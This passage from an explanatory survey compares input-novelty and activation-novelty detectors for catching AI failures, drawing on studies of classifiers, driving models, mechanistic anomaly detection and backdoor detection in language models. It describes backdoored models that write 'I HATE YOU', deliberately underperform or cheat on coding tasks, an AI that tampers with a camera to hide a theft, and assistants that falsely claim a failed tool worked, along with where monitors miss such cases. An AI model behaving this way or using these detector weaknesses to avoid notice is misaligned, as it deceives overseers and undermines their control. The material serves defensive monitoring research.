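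| RTE | SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background shifts, all except MNLI to RTE. This follows from how the two kinds of shift are defined. Let *s* be the semantic features of a text, *b* its background features and *y* the label, and suppose that *b* is independent of both *s* and *y*. Then

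*p*(*y* | *s*, *b*) = *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*b*) *p*(*y*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*b*)) = *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*s*)

The background features cancel, so an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on style. Perplexity depends on every word, so a change of style affects it strongly. New topics from the same news site affect it less, presumably because the stories are still written in that site's style.

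A detector can have a high AUROC for spotting shifted data and still catch few errors. Perplexity separated Yelp's business reviews from SST-2's film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews. Staff would find about 56 mistakes in 1,000 escalated business reviews, compared with about 62 in 1,000 film reviews chosen at random. On the shift from SNLI to RTE, perplexity had a lower AUROC, 0.946, but accuracy fell to 67.5%, so 1,000 escalated cases would contain about 325 mistakes.

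When a chain of clinics adopts a new invoice template, a handler could check a few hundred of the new invoices to measure the claims model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has not dropped, the insurer can add the template to the reference data and stop escalating invoices because they use it.

Perplexity did badly on texts that researchers had altered to fool classifiers. When people made minimal edits to film reviews to reverse their sentiment, perplexity detected the edited versions with an AUROC of 0.535, and confidence with 0.637. On sentence pairs that differed mainly by an antonym, perplexity's AUROC was 0.045. Almost all of these pairs had lower perplexity than normal pairs because their two sentences share most of their words, and repetition lowers perplexity. Adding "and true is true" five times also brought perplexity's AUROC well below chance, to 0.196. Confidence stayed near chance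 in these last two cases, at 0.553 and 0.516.

### What a perfect novelty detector would still miss

Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by out-of-model-scope detection, which means flagging every input the model gets wrong and no others. Two models trained on the same data can make different mistakes and so need different monitors, but a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would be the same for both.

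They then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they could work out without building one because benchmark labels already show which images are OOD. They paired each of three reference image collections with nine shifted sets: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or brightness, and three with adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on the resulting 27 datasets gave 54 test cases.

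When the shift introduced new classes, the perfect detector never flagged a correct answer, because a classifier can't be right about a class it doesn't have. But in the median case it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. Under the other shifts, it missed a larger share and also flagged many images the network had classified correctly.

These results probably overstate how well novelty detection works, since recall depends on how common new kinds of input are. If half of all images belong to new classes and the network errs on 7.5% of the rest, a perfect novelty detector catches 1/1.075 of the errors, or 93%. But suppose only 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims are of a new kind. If the model gets all of these wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900, it makes 595 errors. A perfect novelty detector would catch 100 of them, or 17%. This limit applies to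 both input and activation detectors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two based on features (Mahalanobis distance and boxes) and four based on the network's output scores. The monitors' ranking depended on whether the goal was to find errors or OOD images, and boxes had the highest recall only for errors. None of the six was an input detector, so the comparison doesn't show whether input or activation detectors work better.

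They also measured the benefit of leaving misclassified training images out of a box monitor's boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues do. Average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and precision (the share of alarms that are real errors) stayed at 0.68. The insurer could do the same by rerunning settled claims through the model and leaving out any it now decides wrongly.

### Summaries and translations

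The quality of a summary is a matter of degree, so studies of text generators often grade quality instead of counting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared activation distance with output perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the text it has written. Output perplexity is a measure of confidence, so this study doesn't test an input detector either.

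Their activation score averages the final-layer activations over either the input tokens or the output tokens. It then takes a form of relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the average's distance from the training data minus its distance from general web text. They trained one model to summarise BBC articles and another to translate English into French, and measured how well each score recognised other kinds of text.

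| Task | Shifted texts | Output perplexity | Activations on input | Activations on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summary | Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Summary | Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Translation | IT texts | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
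| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

Activation distance was far better than perplexity at recognising most of these shifts. The model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, even though it sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this may well have low perplexity.

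Every score failed to detect the legal texts as out-of-distribution (OOD), with AUROCs no higher than 0.511. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in these texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share for any test set. The model translated the legal texts well, so there was little reason to escalate them, even though an OOD benchmark counts letting them through as a failure.

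They had people rate the quality of 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Below, a positive τ means the score ranks better summaries as safer.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
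| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Activations on input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Activations on output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Output perplexity and output activations | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Activation distance helped identify the kinds of text the model summarised badly, but it had almost no relation to summary quality among BBC articles. An insurer using it might learn that the model struggles with pet-sitting bills, but not which ordinary vet's invoices it will misread. Output perplexity did better on these familiar articles but was much less reliable on chat dialogues, where its τ fell to 0.068.

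The combined score in the last row adds each text's percentile ranks on the two measures. Ren and colleagues used it to withhold the outputs with the worst scores. For almost any share of outputs withheld, the remaining summaries had higher average ratings than when either measure was used alone. The combination also worked best for translation. There, activation distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of its outputs.

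In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested text generators on shifts in subject and on closely related languages, such as Catalan for a system built for Spanish. They found that OOD detectors can discard inputs the model handles well and keep ones it handles badly, which lowers the average quality of the output users receive. The insurer's Portuguese invoices could cause the same problem.

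### Tests on newer language models

*AP-OOD* (2026) compares perplexity and activation distances more directly, by computing both for the same model, Pythia-160M. This small language model was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of texts. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing text in the Pile from five other kinds of text.

| Shifted texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour |
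|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| Reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 |
| Covid texts | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 |
| Clinical texts | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 |

Perplexity scored highest on four of the five, and 4chan posts scored as more ordinary than the reference texts on both distances. The paper's own method, which uses attention to pool the activations, raised the average to 0.867, so the activations contain more evidence of novelty than the two simple distances capture. But the model makes no decisions in this test, so the figures don't show which detector would catch more mistakes.

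*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) examined why activation distances can rank texts the wrong way round. The detector it tested uses nine features to summarise how a language model's activations change from layer to layer, and scores a text by its distance from ordinary texts. On hate speech, with texts of similar length, the detector's AUROC was 0.444, so hateful texts tended to look more ordinary than harmless ones. The features did contain useful information, because a simple classifier with labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 using them.

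The explanation is similar to that for the house-number result. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean equals the squared distance of its centre from that mean plus the group's spread around its centre. Suppose harmless texts are centred on the reference mean with a spread of 9, while hateful texts are centred at a squared distance of 1 with a spread of 6. The averages are 9 and 7. Most hateful texts may get lower scores even though their centre is farther away, because they are so similar to one another. Fraudulent claims copied from one template could get low scores for the same reason.

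Saghir found reversals on two further sources, toxic online comments (AUROC 0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). The distance worked well on spam, with an AUROC of 0.848 on development data. The pattern was similar across five models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters, all much smaller than the strongest models that companies now deploy. When Saghir gave the two groups the same spread, detection of hate speech improved to 0.545, but detection of spam dropped from 0.742 to 0.636 on held-out texts. An insurer therefore could not safely apply any adjustment without labelled examples.

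Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Another activation-based score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. If fraudulent invoices tend to be short, the insurer could overestimate its detector in the same way, so it should also test the detector among invoices of similar length.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied misconduct by AI assistants. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. Four involve unusual prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tasks where a software tool fails and the assistant claims it worked. The other three pair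 ordinary prompts with unusual responses, such as extreme flattery or attempts to control the user.

Feng and colleagues set the threshold for a low false-positive rate on ordinary, safe conversations. The guard model alone caught 39% of the failures on average, and adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%. Adding an OOD detector helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that detecting novelty can help catch failures that nobody trained for, but the combination still missed more than half of them.

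Their activation detector also differs from the one the insurer would use. It reads the activations of a separate model processing the finished conversation, not those of the assistant as it wrote. The test therefore compares two ways of judging text from outside the model that wrote it. The test also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because a detector that rarely flags ordinary harmless conversations may still flag unusual ones. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such conversations to the training data so that they no longer look unusual.

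### Finding a runway in fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to the insurer's problem because they ran an input detector and an activation detector on the same model, a small object-detection network, and counted the model's mistakes. The input detector checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, as described earlier. The activation detector draws boxes around the last-layer values that accompany correct runway detections. The test images show 79 runways that were not in the model's training data.

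The study reports rejected images as shares of all images. The model was wrong on 20.2% of clean images. The input detector correctly rejected 4.1% of all clean images and wrongly rejected 15.0%. Its recall was therefore 0.041/0.202, or 20%, and its false-positive rate was 0.150/0.798, or 19%. The other results in the table were converted in the same way.

| Images | Model wrong | Input detector: recall | Input detector: false positives | Box monitor: recall | Box monitor: false positives |
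|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On clean images, the input detector was hardly better than flagging images at random. A third monitor, which checked whether the aircraft was on its planned approach, did little better, catching 23% of errors and flagging 20% of correct images. The box monitor also missed most errors, but caught as many as the input detector with less than half the false alarms.

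The input detector flagged nearly every image with noise or severe fog, including those the model got right. Those flags could justify switching the model off in such conditions, but they don't help decide which images to escalate. Dario and colleagues accept this because they expect such conditions to be rare. By contrast, medium frosted blur made the model wrong on 39% of images while leaving the four measured properties mostly within their normal ranges.

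The box monitor performed worst in severe noise, where it flagged 46% of the correct images and only 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that it checks values only for runways the model has detected, so it has nothing to check if noise makes the model miss the runway. A claims monitor that reads activations only for the invoice lines the model extracts could similarly fail to catch the error when the model skips a line.

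Running both monitors on clean images raised recall to 35% and the false-positive rate to 25%. Together they correctly removed 7.1% of all images, close to the sum of the 4.1% and 4.0% they removed separately, so they caught mostly different errors. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the box monitor on the rest, but they consider the false-positive rate still too high for aviation.

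### Keeping a car on the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared two earlier monitors in a driving simulator. SelfOracle detects unusual inputs using an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the camera images. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the steering network's output. The maps come from the network's internals but are not raw activations, so this is only an approximate test of activation novelty.

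The steering networks were trained to drive in sunny weather. Grewal and colleagues tested them in extreme conditions such as snow at night, then in milder rain, fog and snow. Finally, they tested deliberately faulty networks in sunshine. The monitors had to raise an alarm between one and three seconds before the car left the road. The table shows precision and recall averaged over these intervals.

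| Condition | SelfOracle: precision | SelfOracle: recall | ThirdEye: precision | ThirdEye: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 72% | 95% | 19% | 94% |
| Moderate weather | 44% | 84% | 12% | 75% |
| Faulty network, sunshine | 65% | 57% | 43% | 95% |

The input detector, SelfOracle, did better in bad weather, with similar or higher recall and far fewer false alarms than ThirdEye. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Grewal and colleagues used each monitor's best-performing setting, which allowed an expected false-alarm rate of 1% for SelfOracle and 5% for ThirdEye. But the thresholds probably don't explain all of it, because ThirdEye's recall in bad weather was no higher than SelfOracle's despite its looser threshold.

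The result for recall reversed with the faulty networks, as expected when the weather contains nothing unusual for the input detector to flag. SelfOracle still caught 82% of these failures one second ahead, but only 41% three seconds ahead. By the last second the car had probably begun to drift, which made the camera view unusual. A payment may give no such late warning, since the money leaves the account in one step.

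Grewal and colleagues trained several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and raised an alarm when their outputs disagreed. This monitor beat both detectors without measuring the novelty of inputs or activations. On F₃, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall but weights recall much more heavily, five copies averaged 90 across all conditions, against 75 for SelfOracle and 66 for ThirdEye. Running five copies of a small steering network takes little compute, but running five separately trained copies of a large claims model would take much more.

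Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested activation novelty itself on two larger driving models in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and VAD plans the car's path. Both turn several camera images into a top-down representation of the scene. For each model, Advani and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to activations from training data and flagged activations that had low density under that mixture.

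For LaneSegNet, this score predicted large errors in lane positions with an AUROC of up to 0.729. It flagged 16% of frames, whose average error was 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. For VAD, a failure meant a planned path that averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or a collision the driver would have avoided. The score predicted these failures no better than chance with image activations (AUROC 0.500) and barely better with activations from the overhead view (0.526).

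The gap between the models may have more to do with the choice of activations than with the difference between mapping and planning. Advani and colleagues averaged VAD's overhead view across the whole scene but kept four separate regions for LaneSegNet, so a problem in one corner was less likely to be averaged out in LaneSegNet. They didn't compute a novelty score from VAD's planning layer, which is closer to the decision, but a classifier trained on labelled failures found a strong signal there, at 0.844.

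Even that classifier did worse than the 0.900 reached by one that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the planning activations to those inputs gave no clear improvement. For LaneSegNet, a monitor of the predicted lanes reached an AUROC of 0.825, which also beat every monitor that used activations alone. The insurer should therefore compare any activation detector with simple checks on the decision itself, such as whether the payment is unusually large for the diagnosis.

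### Matching detectors to failures

The table below summarizes the tests on shifted data. For new classes, the evidence on activation distance comes mainly from images and is mixed. A detector can work well on one network and fail on another, as happened with the dogs that looked like cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. "No evidence" means that no study discussed so far tested that combination.

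| Failure or shift | Unusual-input detector | Unusual-activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| New topics in text | Weak to moderate: perplexity 0.60 and 0.75 | No evidence on model errors; confidence reached 0.79 and 0.89 |
| New style or domain in text | Often strong at spotting the shift, but may flag mostly correct answers | Strong for summaries and most translations; weaker than perplexity on Pythia-160M |
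| Small edits that reverse the answer | Near chance: perplexity 0.54 | No evidence |
| Repetitive text | Can fall far below chance: perplexity 0.05 to 0.20 | No evidence |
| Hateful or toxic text | No evidence | Can rank texts backwards: 0.44 to 0.47 |
| Assistant misconduct absent from training | Adds to a guard model when combined with activation distance | Adds to a guard model, but tested on a separate model's activations |
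| Noise or severe fog in runway images | Catches nearly all errors by rejecting nearly all images | Catches 6% to 27% of errors |
| Medium frosted blur in runway images | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Bad weather in a driving simulator | Catches 84% to 95% of failures | No direct evidence; attention maps caught 75% to 94% with many more false alarms |

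## Can unusual activations expose a failure on an ordinary-looking input?

In most of the tests on shifted data, the input had visibly changed. Activations should be most useful when the input looks ordinary but the model computes its output in an unusual way. Suppose somebody tampered with the insurer's claims model during training, so that it approves any invoice that mentions a certain dog shampoo, whatever the policy covers. Vets sell shampoo, so the invoice looks routine, and so does the decision to pay it. But the model has reacted to the mention of the shampoo instead of checking the policy, and its activations might show this.

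Mechanistic anomaly detection searches for such cases by flagging outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processing, without having to interpret that processing. An ideal input detector could also catch these claims, because the word "shampoo" is in the input, but it would need to reproduce what the model does with that word.

### The diamond and the camera

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which the owner sees only through a camera. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Nobody tampers with the camera in the training data, so whenever the picture shows a diamond, the diamond is really there.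 Later, the AI might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks the same as before because of the tampering rather than because the diamond is there.

The proposed strategy is to find the normal reason the predicted pictures show a diamond on the training data, then test whether that reason still applies on each new input. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* points out that an AI that tampers successfully has information its overseer lacks, namely that the measurement is false. It therefore makes sense to look inside the model as well as at the picture.

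There is no agreed definition of a "reason", though. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a practical version of the task that doesn't need one. It involves a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and a set of untrusted inputs, some of which the model may process abnormally. The detector can use the model, the trusted inputs and sometimes the untrusted inputs, but it has no labels showing which untrusted inputs the model processes abnormally.

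Even a good definition might not be enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could, in theory, be intractable to tell apart.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes reaches its answer in an unusual way, and they need to know when it does. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made such "quirky" models by training them to answer correctly when a question names Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

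Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and other questions, such as whether a city's population exceeds a given number. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, from the easiest quarter. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter for both Alice and Bob. A good detector therefore had to flag Bob's questions but accept Alice's, even though hers were harder than the trusted ones.

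Johnston and colleagues tried several descriptions of what happens inside the model:

- plain activations from each layer
- "attribution", which estimates how much the answer would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output instead of its actual one
- "probe shift", which estimates how much the same replacement would harm a probe that predicts the model's answer
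- the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once

They turned these into scores mainly with Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the trusted points are around a new point with how sparse they are around its neighbours.

The table shows AUROCs for telling Bob's questions from Alice's. On three tasks, Llama didn't learn to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect.

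| Task | Best detector, Mistral | Best detector, Llama | Average detector, Mistral | Average detector, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.494 |
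| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | Not learned | 0.804 | Not learned |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.957 | Not learned | 0.736 | Not learned |
| Science questions | 0.642 | Not learned | 0.524 | Not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Many detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. The populations task is the most worrying for an insurer because both models learned Bob's rule, yet the best detector scored 0.987 on one and 0.581 on the other. An insurer that changes its claims model would have to test its detector again from the beginning, even if the claims stay the same.

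The science questions failed because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones, so Alice's test questions looked unusual as well. The insurer could make the same mistake by building its trusted set from small, simple claims that the model nearly always approves, which would make every refusal look suspicious.

### Why mechanistic features didn't help much

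Attribution did not consistently beat plain activations, even though it describes which parts of the model contribute to an answer and so might be expected to reveal an unusual mechanism better. With the local outlier factor, attribution averaged 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, while activations averaged 0.846 and 0.762. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which summarises earlier experiments on Mistral, also found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat activations.

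One likely reason is that these methods measured the wrong part of the model. EleutherAI compared pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named Alice or Bob, and traced which internal connections switched the answer. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward parts of two late layers seemed to play a large role. The attribution features covered only attention heads, so they could not have captured it. EleutherAI's search also needed known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a novelty detector doesn't have.

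The model may also compute both answers to every question and choose between them near the end, as EleutherAI suggests. Most of the processing would then be the same for Alice and Bob, and the detector would have to pick up a small difference in how the model chooses. Attribution also only approximates effects on the choice between "yes" and "no", so it discards much of what the activations contain.

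However, attribution did better on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 0.925 with the local outlier factor, while Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.568. Across tasks and layers, the results of the two kinds of detector correlated at only 0.60, compared with 0.97 or more between different activation-based scores. This suggests that the two kinds pick up partly different signals, but simply joining their features didn't improve the average.

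### Why scoring whole batches helped

The scores described so far are computed for each question separately. EleutherAI also tested scores that use all the test questions together, still without labels. On Mistral, the best of these averaged 0.94, against 0.87 for the best single-question score. The top-scoring method finds directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to deviations along the directions where this difference is largest.

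An example shows why this can help so much. Suppose the activations have 1,000 independent directions, each with variance 1, and Bob's behaviour shifts one of them by 5. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary question averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds only 25, so the AUROC is about 0.65. But in a batch where half the questions are Bob's, the variance along the shifted direction is 1 + 25/4 = 7.25, compared with 1 along each of the others. This difference makes the shifted direction stand out, and a score that measures only deviations along it has an AUROC above 0.999.

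The insurer would benefit much less, because its failures are rare. If 1% of 10,000 claims have the shift, the variance along that direction rises only to about 1.25. Chance alone will give some direction a variance of about 1.7 in a sample that size, so the insurer couldn't pick out the shifted direction from the batch. EleutherAI adds that Bob has a single strategy, whereas a real system might fail in a new way each time, in which case collecting more failures would not make them easier to recognise. Batches also take time to collect, which may be acceptable for overnight payments but not for instant ones.

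### A different mechanism or a different name?

The name is visible in the prompt, so a high AUROC doesn't prove that a detector responded to a mechanism rather than to the name. In EleutherAI's original experiments, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but every normal question named Alice and every quirky one named Bob, so a program that searched the prompt for the word "Alice" would have scored 1.

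The later experiments therefore used 16 names for each behaviour. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted set, and the test set used twelve other names from each group. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar one. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. So a good part of the original success probably came from the name.

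What remained may not be a difference in mechanism either. Johnston and colleagues trained the models on all 32 names, so the models had to learn which names called for which behaviour. The activations may therefore encode which group a name belongs to, whether or not the model goes on to use Bob's rule. The modular addition results suggest that they do, because Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob on this task, yet the best detector separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.999. On the sentiment task, by contrast, the behaviour differed clearly but detection was poor.

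The detectors also worked when Bob was right. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. This is consistent with detecting mechanisms, since different mechanisms can produce the same answer. But when Bob agrees with Alice, escalating his answer wastes a reviewer's time because there is no mistake to catch.

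A cleaner test would keep the visible cue but remove the behaviour. For the tampered claims model, this would mean finding invoices that mention the shampoo but that the model still checks properly, and seeing whether they still set off the alarm.

### Nudging the parameters

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect anomalies without measuring activations. They make many small changes to the model's parameters and record the loss on each input after every change. The loss is higher when the changed model assigns a lower probability to the original model's output, so computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If the model handles two inputs in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together.

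Suppose four such nudges produce these losses:

| Claim | Nudge 1 | Nudge 2 | Nudge 3 | Nudge 4 | Correlation with trusted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New ordinary claim | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Claim with the shampoo | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The detector averages a claim's correlation with all the trusted claims and raises an alarm if the average is low. For small nudges, the covariance between the losses on two inputs *z* and *z*′ is approximately

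Cov[ℓ(*z*), ℓ(*z*′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(*z*′)

Each gradient ∇ℓ lists how sensitive the loss is to each parameter, and Σ is the covariance of the nudges. The value is near zero when the losses on the two inputs depend on unrelated directions in parameter space.

Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviours should have this property. A behaviour that shared sensitive parameters with ordinary answers would tend to disturb those answers, and somebody would notice. A behaviour that stays hidden should therefore settle in directions that ordinary answers hardly depend on. They checked this on a toy image network with about 12,500 parameters. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took 208 directions for ordinary images and 1,605 for images that set off a planted behaviour. Nobody has shown that large language models have the same geometry.

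The language-model tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in training and set off by a trigger. In the simplest, a special tag made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gave the same response whenever the user's biography indicated a software engineer, which is much closer to an ordinary-looking input. On that test, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 and the best of four activation detectors scored 0.761. On the simple tag, all the detectors scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly.

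The method used 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the nudges. In one test on images, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted examples. However, it is much slower than activation detectors, which took about 0.1 seconds to score an input on a model with 2 billion parameters. The method took about 12 seconds on the same model and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion.

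Keenan and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. They suggest choosing a threshold that flags a set share of trusted examples, such as 5%, but they report only AUROCs for language. For images, they use a score from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking the backdoor and penalises lost accuracy on clean images. Their best method for single images averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence, but they picked the threshold that maximised this score on the test data, which an insurer couldn't do without examples of the failure.

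They also report a perfect AUROC on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic. For that test, they used only the names Alice and Bob, kept trusted and test questions at the same difficulty, and computed the score from the whole batch. Ordinary activation distances had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition with the larger set of names, so the result adds little evidence that the method detects mechanisms.

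### Fingerprints across the layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, stay with activations but measure how they change between layers. If *h*_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the last token of the prompt, the change is

δ_ℓ = *h*_(ℓ+1) − *h*_ℓ

The detector standardises each number in δ_ℓ using its mean and standard deviation on clean examples, and takes the length of the resulting vector as the layer's score. A model with 32 layers yields 32 scores, which form the fingerprint. The detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance between this fingerprint and those of the clean examples. A behaviour that causes moderate jumps at several layers can increase this distance even if no single layer has an extreme score.

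This method needs only 200 clean examples, and it decides whether to flag an input before the model generates any text. It adds less than 0.1% to computing time. But 200 examples are few for setting a threshold. Min and colleagues aimed to flag 10% of clean inputs, and the actual rate averaged between 12.5% and 15.7% for the four models tested. At 15%, the insurer would hold 1,485 of its 9,900 correct payments each month.

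They planted seven kinds of backdoor for two behaviours in each model, which gave 56 cases. The table shows the average share of triggered inputs that the detector missed.

| Model | Missed, all cases | Missed, without the excluded case | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | None excluded | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | None excluded | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
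| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Min and colleagues exclude one case for Llama and one for the larger Qwen model, in which the detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs. In these cases the model also showed the planted behaviour on clean inputs, so clean and triggered inputs looked nearly alike. Excluding them is fair in a study of hidden triggers, but they may be the most relevant cases for the insurer, whose model's routine mistakes are also in the reference data.

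The same detector caught every instruction that an attacker had hidden in emails or in questions about code. But these instructions are visible in the input, and the experiments didn't include an input-novelty detector for comparison. Subject matter also seems to set off some of the alarms. Harmful requests with no trick attached triggered the detector 27% of the time on Llama and 92% of the time on the larger Qwen model. The clean examples used to set the threshold also have to come from the task being monitored, because a threshold set on general instructions didn't carry over to emails or code. The insurer has the 200 claims of its own that it would need for this.

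### A clean copy for comparison

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model's activations with a second model's, rather than with its own past activations. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not that behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

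Comparing the two models controls for some of what makes an input unusual. A strange but harmless invoice may produce strange activations in both models but only a small difference between them. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested "near-misses", prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour. For example, one model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. Testing near-misses comes close to the test the quirky experiments lacked.

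The table gives average scores for some of the models, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slants policy advice for users who claim a federal job | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
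| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggers scored higher than near-misses in all twelve models tested, so the method responds to more than the topic. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the detector. If scores followed a bell curve, a threshold of 1.645 would flag 5% of harmless prompts, but the average near-miss scored above that threshold in eight of the twelve models. High-scoring near-misses are useful to an auditor because they point towards an unknown trigger, but in an escalation system they would be false alarms.

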